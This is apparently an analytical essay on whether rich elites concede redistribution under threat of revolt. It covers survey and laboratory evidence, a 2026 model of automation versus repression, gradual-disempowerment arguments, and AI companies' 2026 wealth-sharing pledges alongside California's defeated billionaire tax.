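Rich people may also worry that inequality will lead to crime. In *The Externalities of Inequality*, Rueda and Stegmueller used European Social Survey data from 2002 to 2009, covering 129 regions in 14 western European countries. Respondents said how much they agreed that the government should reduce income differences, and how safe they felt walking alone in the dark. Across the whole sample, 68 percent agreed or strongly agreed with reducing income differences.

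Poorer people supported redistribution to a similar degree wherever they lived. Richer people supported it more in unequal regions than in equal ones, and Rueda and Stegmueller attribute this to their greater fear of crime. They argue that poorer people think mainly about the money they would receive, because they need it now. Benefits made up 72 percent of disposable income for the poorest tenth of households, while taxes took 28 percent of the market income of the richest tenth. The rich can therefore give more weight to long-term dangers.

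The argument depends on what people fear, which may differ from the danger they face. Older research found that elderly women had the lowest rates of victimisation but the greatest fear of crime. Similarly, an elite might concede because of a mostly imaginary threat.

To separate the effect of fear from other influences, Rueda and Stegmueller used whether someone in the household had been a victim of crime. They assumed that being a victim changes support for redistribution only by making people more afraid. This is questionable because a victim might also become angrier with the poor or lose confidence in the government.

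A frightened person could also demand more police instead of more redistribution, which is the same choice an elite faces between repression and concession. Rueda and Stegmueller think rich Europeans see policing and redistribution as complementary. They suggest that private security and gated communities are more common in the United States, so fear might have a different effect there.

This is the best survey evidence here that rich people support redistribution for their own safety, but the threat it covers is crime, not revolt. Revolutions are much rarer than burglaries, and one could ruin everyone who is rich rather than harm a single household. The "rich" in this study were also people with incomes well above their country's average, few of whom would have had a fortune to lose in a revolution.

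### Laboratory games with a threat of overthrow

Laboratory experiments let researchers control the threat of overthrow and observe what people give up. In *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?*, Chatziathanasiou, Hippel and Kurschilgen (2020) designed a game in which players meet in pairs over many rounds, and each decides whether to claim or concede a prize. They earn money only if one claims and the other concedes, and the claimant earns more. A lottery ranks the players, and the higher-ranked player in each pair is supposed to claim.

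Suppose that claiming successfully earns 10 and conceding earns 2. If everyone ignored the ranks, in equilibrium each player would claim five times out of six. Most pairs would then earn nothing, and the average player would earn about 1.7 per round. Even a player at the bottom, who always has to concede, earns more than that when everyone respects the ranks.

In some versions of the game, players could overthrow the ranking by disobeying it. If enough of them did so in the same round, a new lottery gave everyone a new rank. For example, with 20 rounds left, an overthrow might take five rounds of disobedience, during which nobody would earn anything. The lowest-ranked player would earn 40 by obeying but could expect 90 from an overthrow, because a new rank would bring an average of 6 in each of the last 15 rounds.

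In some versions, high-ranking players could also share their earnings. In the example, a transfer of 2.5 per round would make the player at the bottom as well off obeying as overthrowing the hierarchy. The player at the top would keep 150, compared with the 90 they could expect after an overthrow, so a selfish player who understood this would share.

Most high-ranking players did not share enough to prevent an overthrow, and overthrows were frequent. On average, the possibility of an overthrow did not make high-ranking players give more. Those who lost their rank suffered a large fall in earnings that they could have prevented.

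In groups that had overthrows only in the first half of the game, high-ranking players gave more than in the unstable groups, and players of both high and low rank earned more. Chatziathanasiou and colleagues found little sign that these high-ranking players had learned from their predecessors' mistakes. They had already been generous when their rank was low, and they tended to trust strangers more. The overthrows had replaced selfish leaders with generous ones rather than making selfish leaders share.

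The commitment problem is a weak explanation for this failure. Transfers were voluntary, so nobody could make a binding promise, but low-ranking players could revolt again at any time if the transfers stopped. In the 2000 model, such a constant threat makes transfers believable without the vote. The experiment does not show whether binding promises would have led to larger transfers or fewer overthrows.

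Free riding is a more plausible explanation, because several players held high ranks and each could leave the others to keep the low-ranking players content. Some may also have misjudged the danger, as many of the rulers in Treisman's study did. In a different game about voting on redistribution, Cabrales et al. found that rich players did not respond strategically either. They treated the poor the same way whether or not the poor had worked hard, although rewarding effort could have made both groups better off.

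These games give reason to doubt that people will concede whenever it is in their interest. They are weaker evidence about real elites, who have more at stake, can take advice and may have spent years learning to keep power. The players also got their ranks by lottery and had no police to stop an overthrow.

### Why supporting a tax differs from paying for it

A survey answer has almost no effect on whether a tax passes, so people can express their values at little cost. Suppose a tax would cost a billionaire $50 million, and their answer has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it becomes law. Supporting the tax then costs them $5 on average. If standing up for fairness is worth more than $5 to them, they will say yes.

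The tax's opponents then ask the same billionaire for $1 million, which would reduce its chance of passing by 4 percentage points. The donation would save the billionaire $2 million in tax on average, a net gain of $1 million, so it is worth making unless they would give up more than that to avoid acting against their values. If giving $1 million to the campaign for the tax raised its chance of passing by the same amount, they would lose $3 million on average, including the extra tax. The billionaire could therefore answer the survey honestly and still pay to defeat the tax.

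People may also agree with a general idea but reject every specific version of it. A founder who wants the rich to pay more may think a proposed tax would force founders to sell shares in their companies, or that the government would waste the money. In Broockman and colleagues' survey, more founders disagreed than agreed that the government runs programmes for the poor well.

Survey answers do match some political spending. Technology founders said they favoured Democrats, and the industry's employees and very rich entrepreneurs had for years given more to Democrats than to Republicans. But a donor can support a party because of abortion rights or immigration, or to gain access to its leaders, without wanting to pay the taxes it proposes.

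The average opinion of the rich may also be a poor guide to policy. Maréchal and colleagues compared survey answers from 93 countries with how much taxes and transfers reduced inequality in each country. The preferences of the top 5 percent by income, education and social class did not significantly predict redistribution, while those of the bottom 5 percent did. This was true in both autocracies and democracies. The pattern would appear if rulers feared the poor, but it would also appear if people had grown used to their country's level of redistribution.

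A survey average also counts every rich person equally, while campaign spending depends on the few who care most. If 80 out of 100 billionaires support a tax but give nothing, and five of its opponents give $20 million each, the campaign against the tax will get $100 million from billionaires and the campaign for it will get nothing from them.

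## Models of automation, redistribution and repression

The elites in the historical cases needed other people to farm their land, run their factories, pay taxes and serve in their armies. If AI can do much of this work, that may change what the public can threaten and what an elite must pay to satisfy or control the public. A June 2026 model by Acemoglu and colleagues covers part of this problem. In the model, automation makes owners of capital prefer repression to redistribution, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive.

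### From automation to revolt

In the model, output depends on many tasks, and either capital or labour can do each of them. One group owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. Firms automate a task when capital costs less than labour. Automation makes capital more expensive and labour cheaper, until the two cost the same and firms stop automating. This level of automation maximises output.

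In the simplest version of the model, the capital share equals the share of tasks that firms have automated. Suppose there are 50 units of capital and 50 workers. Firms automate half the tasks, output is 100, and owners and workers receive 50 each.

Some workers then get a chance to revolt. They win if enough of them take part, but each has only a rough idea of how many that is. A worker who joins gives up a wage, *w*, and faces a further burden, *c*, such as the risk of injury. If the revolt succeeds, the worker receives a reward, *b*. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least (*w* + *c*)/*b*.

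If the wage is 30, the cost 10 and the reward 100, workers join only when they see at least a 40 percent chance of success. A worker who is exactly undecided has no idea how many others will join, so every turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. To that worker, a revolt that needs a turnout of 60 percent has a 40 percent chance. Governments that would fall at a turnout of 60 percent or less are therefore overthrown, and stronger ones survive. If all levels of strength are equally likely, the chance that the existing order survives is 40 percent, or

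(*w* + *c*)/*b*.

Acemoglu and colleagues set the reward at β times capital income per worker and describe it as the satisfaction of taking part in a successful movement. Only participants can feel this satisfaction, so workers cannot free ride. It is less clear why the satisfaction should grow in proportion to the owners' income.

Most of the analysis leaves out the extra cost *c*. The chance of survival is then total wages divided by the product of β and total capital income. Automation beyond a certain point lowers this chance because it reduces wages and makes victory more rewarding.

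### Why firms automate more than owners want

The table continues the example with β at 4.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Owners' income if the order survives | Wages | Chance of survival | Owners' expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 84.5 | 18.4 | 66.1 | 90% | 16.5 |
| 50% (the firms' own choice) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| 78% | 84.5 | 66.1 | 18.4 | 7% | 4.6 |

Owners as a group would do best at 22 percent automation, but no single firm has a reason to hold back. A state acting for all the owners could impose a limit. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if this state had no other way to prevent revolt, it would choose the level of automation that maximises wages. Any rise in the owners' income increases the reward for revolt by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel and only wages matter.

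If revolt were impossible, the same owners would prefer 78 percent automation. Output would be lower than at 50 percent, but the fall in wages would more than make up for their loss. When owners fear revolt, they therefore want less automation than the market produces, but they want more once they feel safe.

Some rulers limited automation. Acemoglu and colleagues recall that Elizabeth I told the inventor of a knitting machine that it would ruin her poor subjects by taking away their work. The Roman emperor Vespasian rewarded an engineer who had found a cheap way to move columns, but refused to use the method because the poor needed the wages.

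### Redistribution and repression compared

The state can also tax all incomes and spend the money on public goods. In the model, workers who revolt lose these goods as well as their wages, so the spending makes revolt less attractive. This loss is plausible for benefits that a government can withdraw from particular people, but less so for roads or clean air.

Let *s* be the capital share, and suppose each unit of public spending is worth α to workers. If the state sets the tax rate that is best for owners, they can expect this fraction of output:

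α² / [4β(α − 1 + *s*)].

If it represses instead, it spends a fraction *R* of output, which the owners pay, and a risk χ of successful revolt remains. The owners can then expect

(1 − χ)(*s* − *R*).

In the example below, α is 3, β is 4, repression costs 20 percent of output, and the remaining risk is 5 percent. The level of automation is fixed for now, although the state can choose it in the full model.

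| Capital share | Best tax rate for owners | Chance of survival with redistribution | Owners' expected share of output with redistribution | Owners' expected share of output with repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37.5% | 94% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| 60% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 21.6% | 38.0% |
| 80% | 46.4% | 47% | 20.1% | 57.0% |

The owners prefer redistribution when the capital share is below about 44 percent, and repression when it is higher. Repression costs 20 percent of output in every row, so a larger capital share leaves more for the owners. Redistribution costs more as the capital share rises, because workers with low wages have little to lose and a lot to gain from a revolt. At a capital share of 80 percent, the state taxes nearly half of all income, and the existing order is still more likely to fall than to survive.

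The formula for redistribution applies in this example only if the capital share is above 37.5 percent. Below that, redistribution could remove the risk of revolt entirely.

A stronger threat favours repression, contrary to what a simple theory of fear would predict. If β rose from 4 to 5 at a capital share of 40 percent, redistribution would leave owners with an expected 18.75 percent of output, so they would choose repression, which would still give them 19 percent.

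Repression becomes still more attractive when the state also chooses the level of automation. With 50 units of capital and 50 workers, a state that redistributes would automate 40 percent of tasks, and owners would expect an income of 23. A state that represses would automate 83 percent, and owners would expect 47, even though output would fall to 79. In this version, owners prefer repression at every capital stock for which the formulas hold. The switch at 44 percent therefore applies only if the level of automation is fixed by something outside the state's control, such as the available technology.

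The owners in this model reject redistribution because it is expensive and because they have an alternative that the elite in the 2000 model lacked. The commitment problem does not contribute to this result, because workers can threaten the owners in every period.

The state cannot extend the vote in the main model. It also never combines repression with redistribution, because repression leaves the same 5 percent risk regardless of how well workers live. If contented workers were easier to repress, a mixture might be cheaper than either policy alone.

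### When redistribution survives

Acemoglu and colleagues then let owners save part of their income, so that capital accumulates and automation spreads to nearly every task. Redistribution lasts, for as long as no revolt succeeds, if

β ≤ α / [4(1 − χ)(1 − *R*)].

This condition is easier to meet if the threat is weak, repression is costly or unreliable, or workers value public goods highly. If the condition fails, the state either represses from the start or begins with redistribution and switches to repression once there is enough capital.

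The condition is hard to meet. As automation becomes complete, the formulas hold only if β is more than half of α. Assuming a remaining risk of 5 percent, a state can then meet the condition only if repression costs at least 47 percent of output. In the example Acemoglu and colleagues plot to illustrate a switch, it costs 65 percent. Governments normally spend a far smaller share of output on police and armed forces, although repression can also reduce output by disrupting work and trade.

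Redistribution can still be the elite's better option when repression becomes cheaper, if the threat is weaker than the paper's formulas allow. Under full automation, with α still at 3 and repression costing 20 percent of output, the same reasoning favours redistribution if β is below about 0.72. A tax of no more than 24 percent would then remove the danger completely.

Repression does not make the owners permanently safe. With a 5 percent risk of falling in each period, the order is more likely than not to have fallen after 14 periods. But under full automation and redistribution, with β at 4, the order would have only a 37.5 percent chance of surviving each period.

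In an extension of the model, firms can create new tasks that only people do. They create too few for the owners' safety because each firm ignores how its decision affects the risk of revolt. A state acting for the owners creates the number that maximises output, whether it represses or redistributes, so the new tasks do not change the point at which it switches between the two.

AI may also make repression cheaper, for example by automating surveillance. In the example with fixed automation, if the cost of repression fell from 20 to 10 percent of output, owners would prefer repression at every capital share the formulas cover.

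The same reasoning applies to a society that begins as a democracy, in which workers choose the highest tax the system allows. Using the same figures, owners with 40 percent of income would prefer a coup followed by repression only if the tax exceeded 52.5 percent. That threshold falls to about 29 percent when owners have 80 percent of income, and to 24 percent under full automation. Earlier models linked coups to recessions, but in this one economic growth provides the motive. The model assumes that owners can always carry out the coup, so it can't be used to predict whether they would succeed.

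Acemoglu and colleagues do not test these predictions, and their historical examples are mixed. The Mexican state responded to miners' fears of displacement with repression, while the American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by compensating workers in new ways. They also cite a review of research on the United States and western Europe, which found that people who lose out to new technology tend to turn against the political status quo. Such people may vote for a new party without being willing to revolt.

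### An elite that no longer needs the public

Workers in the model are dangerous because of their numbers. Those who revolt are too small a part of the workforce for their absence to affect production, so the model leaves out the power of a general strike. Other writers think dependence on workers' labor has done more than the fear of revolt to make governments serve their people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have needed citizens for labour, taxes and military service. This has given governments a reason to provide schooling and extend political rights, even where elections were weak or absent. If AI produced most output and taxes on AI profits funded the government, governments would have much less reason to do so.

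*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI to oil in rentier states, whose governments live on income from a natural resource and often do little to raise ordinary people's living standards. It says that governments and companies living on income from AI would get no return from educating people, employing them or supporting the unemployed, so they would stop paying for these things. Power could then depend on land, capital, resources and control of AI.

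Kulveit and colleagues point out that rentier governments, such as those funded by oil, use their wealth to keep the army and other elites loyal. The comparison suggests that a government funded by AI would also have reason to pay whoever could still harm it, though this might be a very small group.

Even a totalitarian ruler needs soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or let the ruler fall. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could replace many of these people and detect unrest before it grows. Unlike human officials, AI systems that remained under control would not build up power of their own or refuse orders out of conscience.

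In the 2026 model, cheaper and more reliable force would lower *R* and χ and so favour repression. But if force became good enough, owners would need neither benefits nor repression. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that any government falls if every potential rebel takes part. Suppose instead that only one in ten of the governments that workers might face would fall even then. With a capital share of 80 percent and β at 4, owners who spent nothing on benefits or repression could expect 72.5 percent of output, compared with 57 percent under repression. This assumes that they already had automated forces for another purpose, such as national defence.

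The model therefore predicts that in a fully automated economy the public has little to lose and remains dangerous, so the owners keep paying to control it. According to the disempowerment argument, the public instead becomes so weak that the owners can ignore it. Which is more likely depends on whether a large crowd could still defeat automated police and soldiers.

Generous redistribution would not remove the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Citizens would live on government payments, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. The state could threaten to stop the payments, and citizens would have no equivalent threat. The commitment problem arises here too, and the public may never get another chance to enforce a promise.

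Kulveit and colleagues also question whether a human elite would stay in charge. Owners and politicians who rely on AI for investment decisions, legal drafting and security may keep their formal authority but lose practical control. Models that assume owners know their interests and can act on them would then be unreliable.

### Persuasion in place of concession

An elite that needs public support can make concessions or try to change people's preferences. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs a majority for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so one large shift costs more than two shifts half the size.

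Suppose 70 percent of the public supports the elite's current policy, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next year. Moving support by 10 points costs 100, and moving it by 20 costs 400. If the elite waits, it has an even chance of paying 400, an expected cost of 200. If it lowers support from 70 to 60 percent now, it pays 100 and has an even chance of paying another 100 later, an expected total of 150. A single elite therefore tends to keep the public closely divided, so that a small shift in opinion is enough to create a majority for whatever it wants next.

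As AI makes persuasion cheaper, public opinion constrains such an elite less, so it has less need to win support through concessions. If two rival elites alternate in power, each has a reason to push opinion far enough towards its own side that the other cannot cheaply reverse the shift. Kunievsky assumes that persuasion works. The model applies equally to an elite that wants to persuade people of something beneficial.

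Persuasion could also stop people from acting on a grievance they still have. Ova argues that people in a crowded city square can see how many others are angry, while people who get personalised media are unsure whether anyone else would join them. In his model, revolts under this uncertainty occur only in extreme conditions. Workers in the 2026 model also have only private information, yet revolts are common when wages are low and victory is very rewarding, so isolation alone may not prevent a revolt.

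In the 2026 model, persuasion might reduce β by making victory seem less rewarding, and this could make redistribution more attractive to the owners. With a capital share of 80 percent, cutting β from 4 to 1 would let them remove the risk of revolt with a 21 percent tax. They would keep 63 percent of output, more than the 57 percent they could expect from repression. Owners might therefore use persuasion to make a small concession enough to prevent revolt, as well as to avoid conceding anything.

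### Replies that alter the model

One reply to these pessimistic arguments is that AI could make society so rich that owners would hardly notice the cost of sharing. Suppose a comfortable life for everyone costs 20 units a year. If output grows from 100 units to 1,000, that cost falls from 20 percent of output to 2 percent. If repression still cost 20 percent of output, it would then be ten times as expensive as sharing.

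The 2026 model assumes that the reward for revolt grows with the owners' income, so the tax that owners prefer approaches half of all income as capital grows. If a fixed standard of living would satisfy people, the reward should instead be a fixed amount, and growth would favour redistribution. But if people also care about status or political power, the owners' growing wealth could sustain the threat of revolt.

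The cost of repression may not grow with output either. If it depends on how many people the state has to watch, it would also become a tiny share of a very large economy. Owners would then compare the cost of supporting each person with the cost of controlling that person.

AI could also make public services cheaper relative to other goods, which would raise α. If the capital share were 80 percent and the other figures were unchanged, owners would prefer redistribution to repression only if each unit of public spending were worth more than ten units to workers. Even if sharing costs owners very little, they still need a reason to do it, and the disempowerment argument is that self-interest may no longer provide one.

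Altruism could lead some owners to support public spending even if revolt were impossible. Modeling this requires changing the owners' objective, but the rest of the model can stay the same. For example, if workers value public spending at three times its cost, an owner who values a dollar for workers at more than a third of a dollar of their own would support it.

Altruistic owners might still use repression to protect the wealth they intended to share. Their influence would depend on who controlled the AI. If only a few people controlled it, whether everyone else had enough to live on could depend on those few people's values. In the 2026 model, the state acts for all owners, so a generous minority could not change its policy, though they could give away their own money.

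### Replies that reject its premises

Owners of AI do not control the state as completely as the model assumes. Their data centres need land, electricity and permits, and their companies need skilled staff. Officials can withhold permits, and engineers can refuse to build a surveillance system. The model can include some of this as a higher cost of repression or a greater risk that it fails. But its central premise is that the state always does what is best for capital owners, which is false when officials act on interests of their own.

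Owners also have to trust whoever controls the forces that protect them. With β at 4 and a capital share of 50 percent, they would prefer redistribution to repression if the chance of those forces taking their wealth were above about 21 percent. With a capital share of 80 percent, the threshold would be about 65 percent. Automating the forces would not remove this danger if somebody else could take control of the systems.

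Owners who depend on officials, engineers and allies can pay these groups directly and leave everyone else with nothing, so this dependence does not necessarily help the public. The public gains only if the groups need its support or choose to defend its interests. Data centres, like land, are hard to move, so their owners have more to fear from heavy taxes and may resist democracy more strongly.

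Rivalry among elites undermines the premise that owners act as one group. A company losing to a competitor may support taxing or breaking up that competitor, and a party may offer benefits to win an election. But rivals seek the public's support only while the public has something to offer, such as votes, money or soldiers. If AI makes these unnecessary, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, rivals can compete for control of AI and ignore everyone else.

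Competition between states has a similar weakness. It once gave governments a reason to keep their citizens loyal, because they needed mass armies, but automated armies might remove that reason. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments will automate defence and administration faster because they fear falling behind one another, which would shorten the period in which human soldiers and officials still have influence.

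Revolt could also come before governments automate their security forces. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People interpret new technology and organise against it, so conflict could slow or redirect the development of AI. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that very advanced AI is coming, whether or not it arrives.

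The workers in the 2026 model respond only to present wages, benefits and rewards. If they could look ahead, the approach of automated force would give them a reason to revolt before it arrived. The example used for the 2000 model shows how large this effect could be. If the poor expected never to threaten the elite again, even the largest transfers would be worth only 1.12 per period to them, compared with 2.0 for a revolution, so they would revolt unless they received something permanent.

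The vote might not be permanent enough, because an elite with automated forces could later cancel it. A commitment device would have to keep working after the public lost the power to enforce it. Share ownership, for example, would help only if courts and officials continued to protect it.

Owners who foresaw this danger would have a reason to automate the security forces before automating most jobs, or to make concessions while workers were still strong. Jedlička uses history to illustrate how such conflicts might change the course of AI, but we cannot predict from history who would win. A failed revolt could lead the government to automate its forces sooner.

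## Pledges and political spending by people who control AI

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, said it would set aside 5 percent of its shares to benefit the public. A day later, Elon Musk promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company. In November, California voters rejected a tax on billionaires after technology investors and other rich opponents spent hundreds of millions of dollars against it.

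Shares could give the public a lasting income from AI, even if most people no longer had jobs or any way to threaten an elite. But if whoever promises the shares can withdraw that promise, it is no more reliable than a promise of transfers.

### What the companies and their owners have offered

Anthropic announced its fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund may make large gifts to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. The board may add another 2 percent of Anthropic's shares for every 50 percent the company's value rises above a baseline. Anthropic made the plan subject to stockholders' approval and said the fund's shares would not pay for lobbying or political donations.

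A month later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic's filing for the sale shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares to the fund, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. The day before, the Associated Press still described the 5 percent as a plan (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Anthropic has not said when the fund will start giving money away.

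Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price. They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches each donated share with up to three more. Anthropic says these commitments together cover roughly 20 percent of its shares.

Musk made his promise on social media after recommending that Anthropic give its shares directly to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*, he intends to hand over the shares in 2027 and says they will be the first of many, but has not explained how. At about $148 for each of the roughly 73 million children in the United States, the gift would be worth close to $11 billion, or roughly 0.6 percent of SpaceX.

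OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has proposed a public fund without saying how it would be financed or what OpenAI would contribute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the proposal, which OpenAI published in a policy paper in April. The Public Wealth Fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns to citizens, including those who own no investments. Separately, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, announced in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year on areas such as curing diseases and the effect of AI on jobs.

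### Whether the promises bind

The table compares these offers with a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, which would make AI companies give half their stock to the public.

| Offer or proposal | Who decides how to use it | Can the promiser withdraw? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic, under rules it has not published | No published rule prevents it | About 5% of Anthropic |
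| Anthropic founders' pledge | Each founder | Yes | About 7% of Anthropic |
| Musk's promise | Musk, then the children's families | Yes, until he hands over the shares | About 0.6% of SpaceX |
| OpenAI's proposed fund | Undecided | OpenAI has promised no shares to it | Undecided |
| Sanders's bill | The government | Only through a new law | 50% of each AI company |

Anthropic's fund is a weak commitment so far, because the company has moved shares to a subsidiary that it owns and nobody outside Anthropic has gained a published right to the money. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more an intention to act later than an act now. According to the same report, published by Boston 25 News, an LLC has to disclose less than a charitable foundation and can spend as slowly as it likes. A foundation must pay out at least 5 percent of its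 endowment each year, which would be about $3.7 billion for a fund of this size.

Anthropic says it chose an LLC so that it could switch between forms of giving. This reason has some merit, since an ordinary charity could not make some of the direct payments to individuals that the fund might make. The choice also brings no immediate tax break, because Anthropic can claim a deduction only when it passes shares on to a public charity.

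Anthropic could make the fund more binding without giving up this flexibility, for example by publishing a minimum annual payout or giving independent trustees the right to sue if the company took the shares back. It has promised to publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

The rule for adding shares is also unclear about how to measure each 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value. If the value rose tenfold and each step were 50 percent of the original baseline, the board could add shares 18 times and bring the fund to 41 percent of the company. If each step had to be 50 percent above the last one, the board could add shares only five times, and the fund would reach 15 percent. Under either reading, the board could decide not to add any shares.

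The founders' pledge is larger but easier to break. Anthropic's filing describes it as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients. The founders cannot sell most of their shares yet, in some cases until November 2027, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking the pledge now.

Musk's promise could be the most binding of these, even though he has published no terms, because he could not take back a share once a child owned it. But a single gift of $148 would do little to replace a lost wage, and a family that sold the share would no longer benefit from the company's growth.

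Two early investors in Anthropic have already given up more control than any of these promises requires. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They may still influence how the nonprofit spends the money.

### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more binding promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became a substantial share of the world economy. The company would sign before it knew whether it would make such profits.

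Suppose the contract required a company to pay 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of world output, and world output was $120 trillion. A company with profits of $1 trillion would owe nothing, and one with profits of $2 trillion would owe $160 billion.

A company can make this promise cheaply while a windfall looks unlikely. If it sees a 1 percent chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, the contract's expected cost for that year is $1.6 billion. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected cost rises to $32 billion. A company that would gladly sign early might therefore refuse once a windfall looked likely.

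Anthropic's fund already owns shares, so unlike the Windfall Clause, it could help people even if the company's profits never became extreme. An advantage of the clause is that someone outside the company could sue to enforce it. A company might still avoid paying by moving its profits to a business that had not signed, and courts could not enforce the contract if the company became too powerful for them to control.

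### Money without control

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that those who lead the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power," a higher standard than giving away money alone. In the same passage, quoted on the website *soup of numbers and operations*, he praises Rockefeller and Carnegie for feeling an obligation to society. The passage comes from his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends more for its remedies than its warnings.

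Carnegie is an awkward example because he gave away a fortune but broke his workers' union. Anthropic shares power more widely than he did, though not with the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. But a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

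The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but a committee that the founders will probably control must approve the nominee. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says the real test will come when serving the public becomes expensive.

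The benefit fund does not change who controls the company. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* that the fund holds Class N shares, which normally carry no vote.

None of these pledges gives the public a power comparable to the vote in the 2000 model. People who received payments from Anthropic's fund would have to trust the company to continue them.

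Even Sanders's bill might not give the public control. If the government owned every ordinary voting share in Anthropic, it would have only 49.9 percent of the votes on most matters, and the trust would still elect most of the board. To gain control, the government would have to change the company's voting rules as well as take its shares.

### Proposals for public ownership

Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI companies built their systems from the work of the world's writers, artists and other creators. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion at the price of its share sale, compared with $70 billion for the benefit fund. If each were divided equally among American adults, every adult would get about $2,800 from half the company or about $265 from the fund.

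Sanders's idea appears to be popular. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc also lists objections, including property rights, the risk of discouraging investment and doubts about how many jobs AI will destroy.

She also warns that the wording of the question may have affected the answers. Most respondents had probably never heard a campaign against the idea, which is an equally serious problem. In California, support for the billionaire tax fell before the vote, even though more voters agreed than disagreed with higher taxes on billionaires. Support for public ownership might also fall if AI companies spent heavily against it.

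President Trump has also shown interest in some form of public stake. In June he said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) writes that such a plan could benefit the companies because it might protect them from regulation and competition.

Suppose a new safety rule would reduce the value of AI companies by $100 billion. If the public owned half their shares, it would bear $50 billion of the loss, and a government that relied on the income might hesitate to pass the rule. Giving the public a large stake would cost the owners money, but it could also protect their remaining shares from regulation that would lower their value.

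### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of people who had more than $1 billion and lived in California on 1 January 2026. Estimates of how many people would have owed it range from about 200 to 250. A healthcare workers' union led the campaign for the tax and expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly to replace federal healthcare money. State analysts expected it to raise tens of billions.

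Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in an uncertified count by the Associated Press, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars new taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property, as well as retroactive taxes. Only another public vote can overturn this ban, according to an Associated Press report on the television station WFTV's website.

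The main committee opposing the tax raised more than $333 million. Jefferson Public Radio puts all donations from very wealthy opponents at $378.4 million, compared with $33.5 million for the campaign in favour. Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* reports that about 80 people gave to the main committee. Its largest donors were:

- Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, $102 million
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, more than $40 million
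- John Doerr, an investor, $40 million
- Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, $33 million

These four provided nearly two-thirds of the committee's money. Most of them do not run companies that develop advanced AI, so the campaign is better evidence about rich technology investors in general than about the people who control AI.

The donors limited free riding by pressing one another to give more. About two dozen of them or their representatives held a call every Tuesday for months, where they also looked at polls and advertisements. In the last six weeks, more than two-thirds of donations to the committee were in stock, which spared the donors tax on the increase in its value and left them more to give. At a tax rate of 30 percent, a donor who sold $1 million in stock that had cost almost nothing would have had only about $700,000 left to donate.

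Self-interest could easily justify donations of this size. Brin's fortune was about $260 billion, so a 5 percent tax would have cost him about $13 billion. If he had expected to pay it, spending $102 million would have made sense even if it reduced the chance of the tax passing by only 0.8 percentage points.

But Brin had moved to Nevada before the date that determined who would owe the tax. If he thought California had only a 10 percent chance of still collecting it from him, his donation would have had to reduce the measure's chance of passing by nearly 8 percentage points to break even. He may have thought the campaign was that effective, or worried about similar taxes elsewhere. His stated reason was political. Dolan and Iyer, in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*, report that he compared the tax to the society his family had left in Moscow and said he did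 not want California to adopt socialism.

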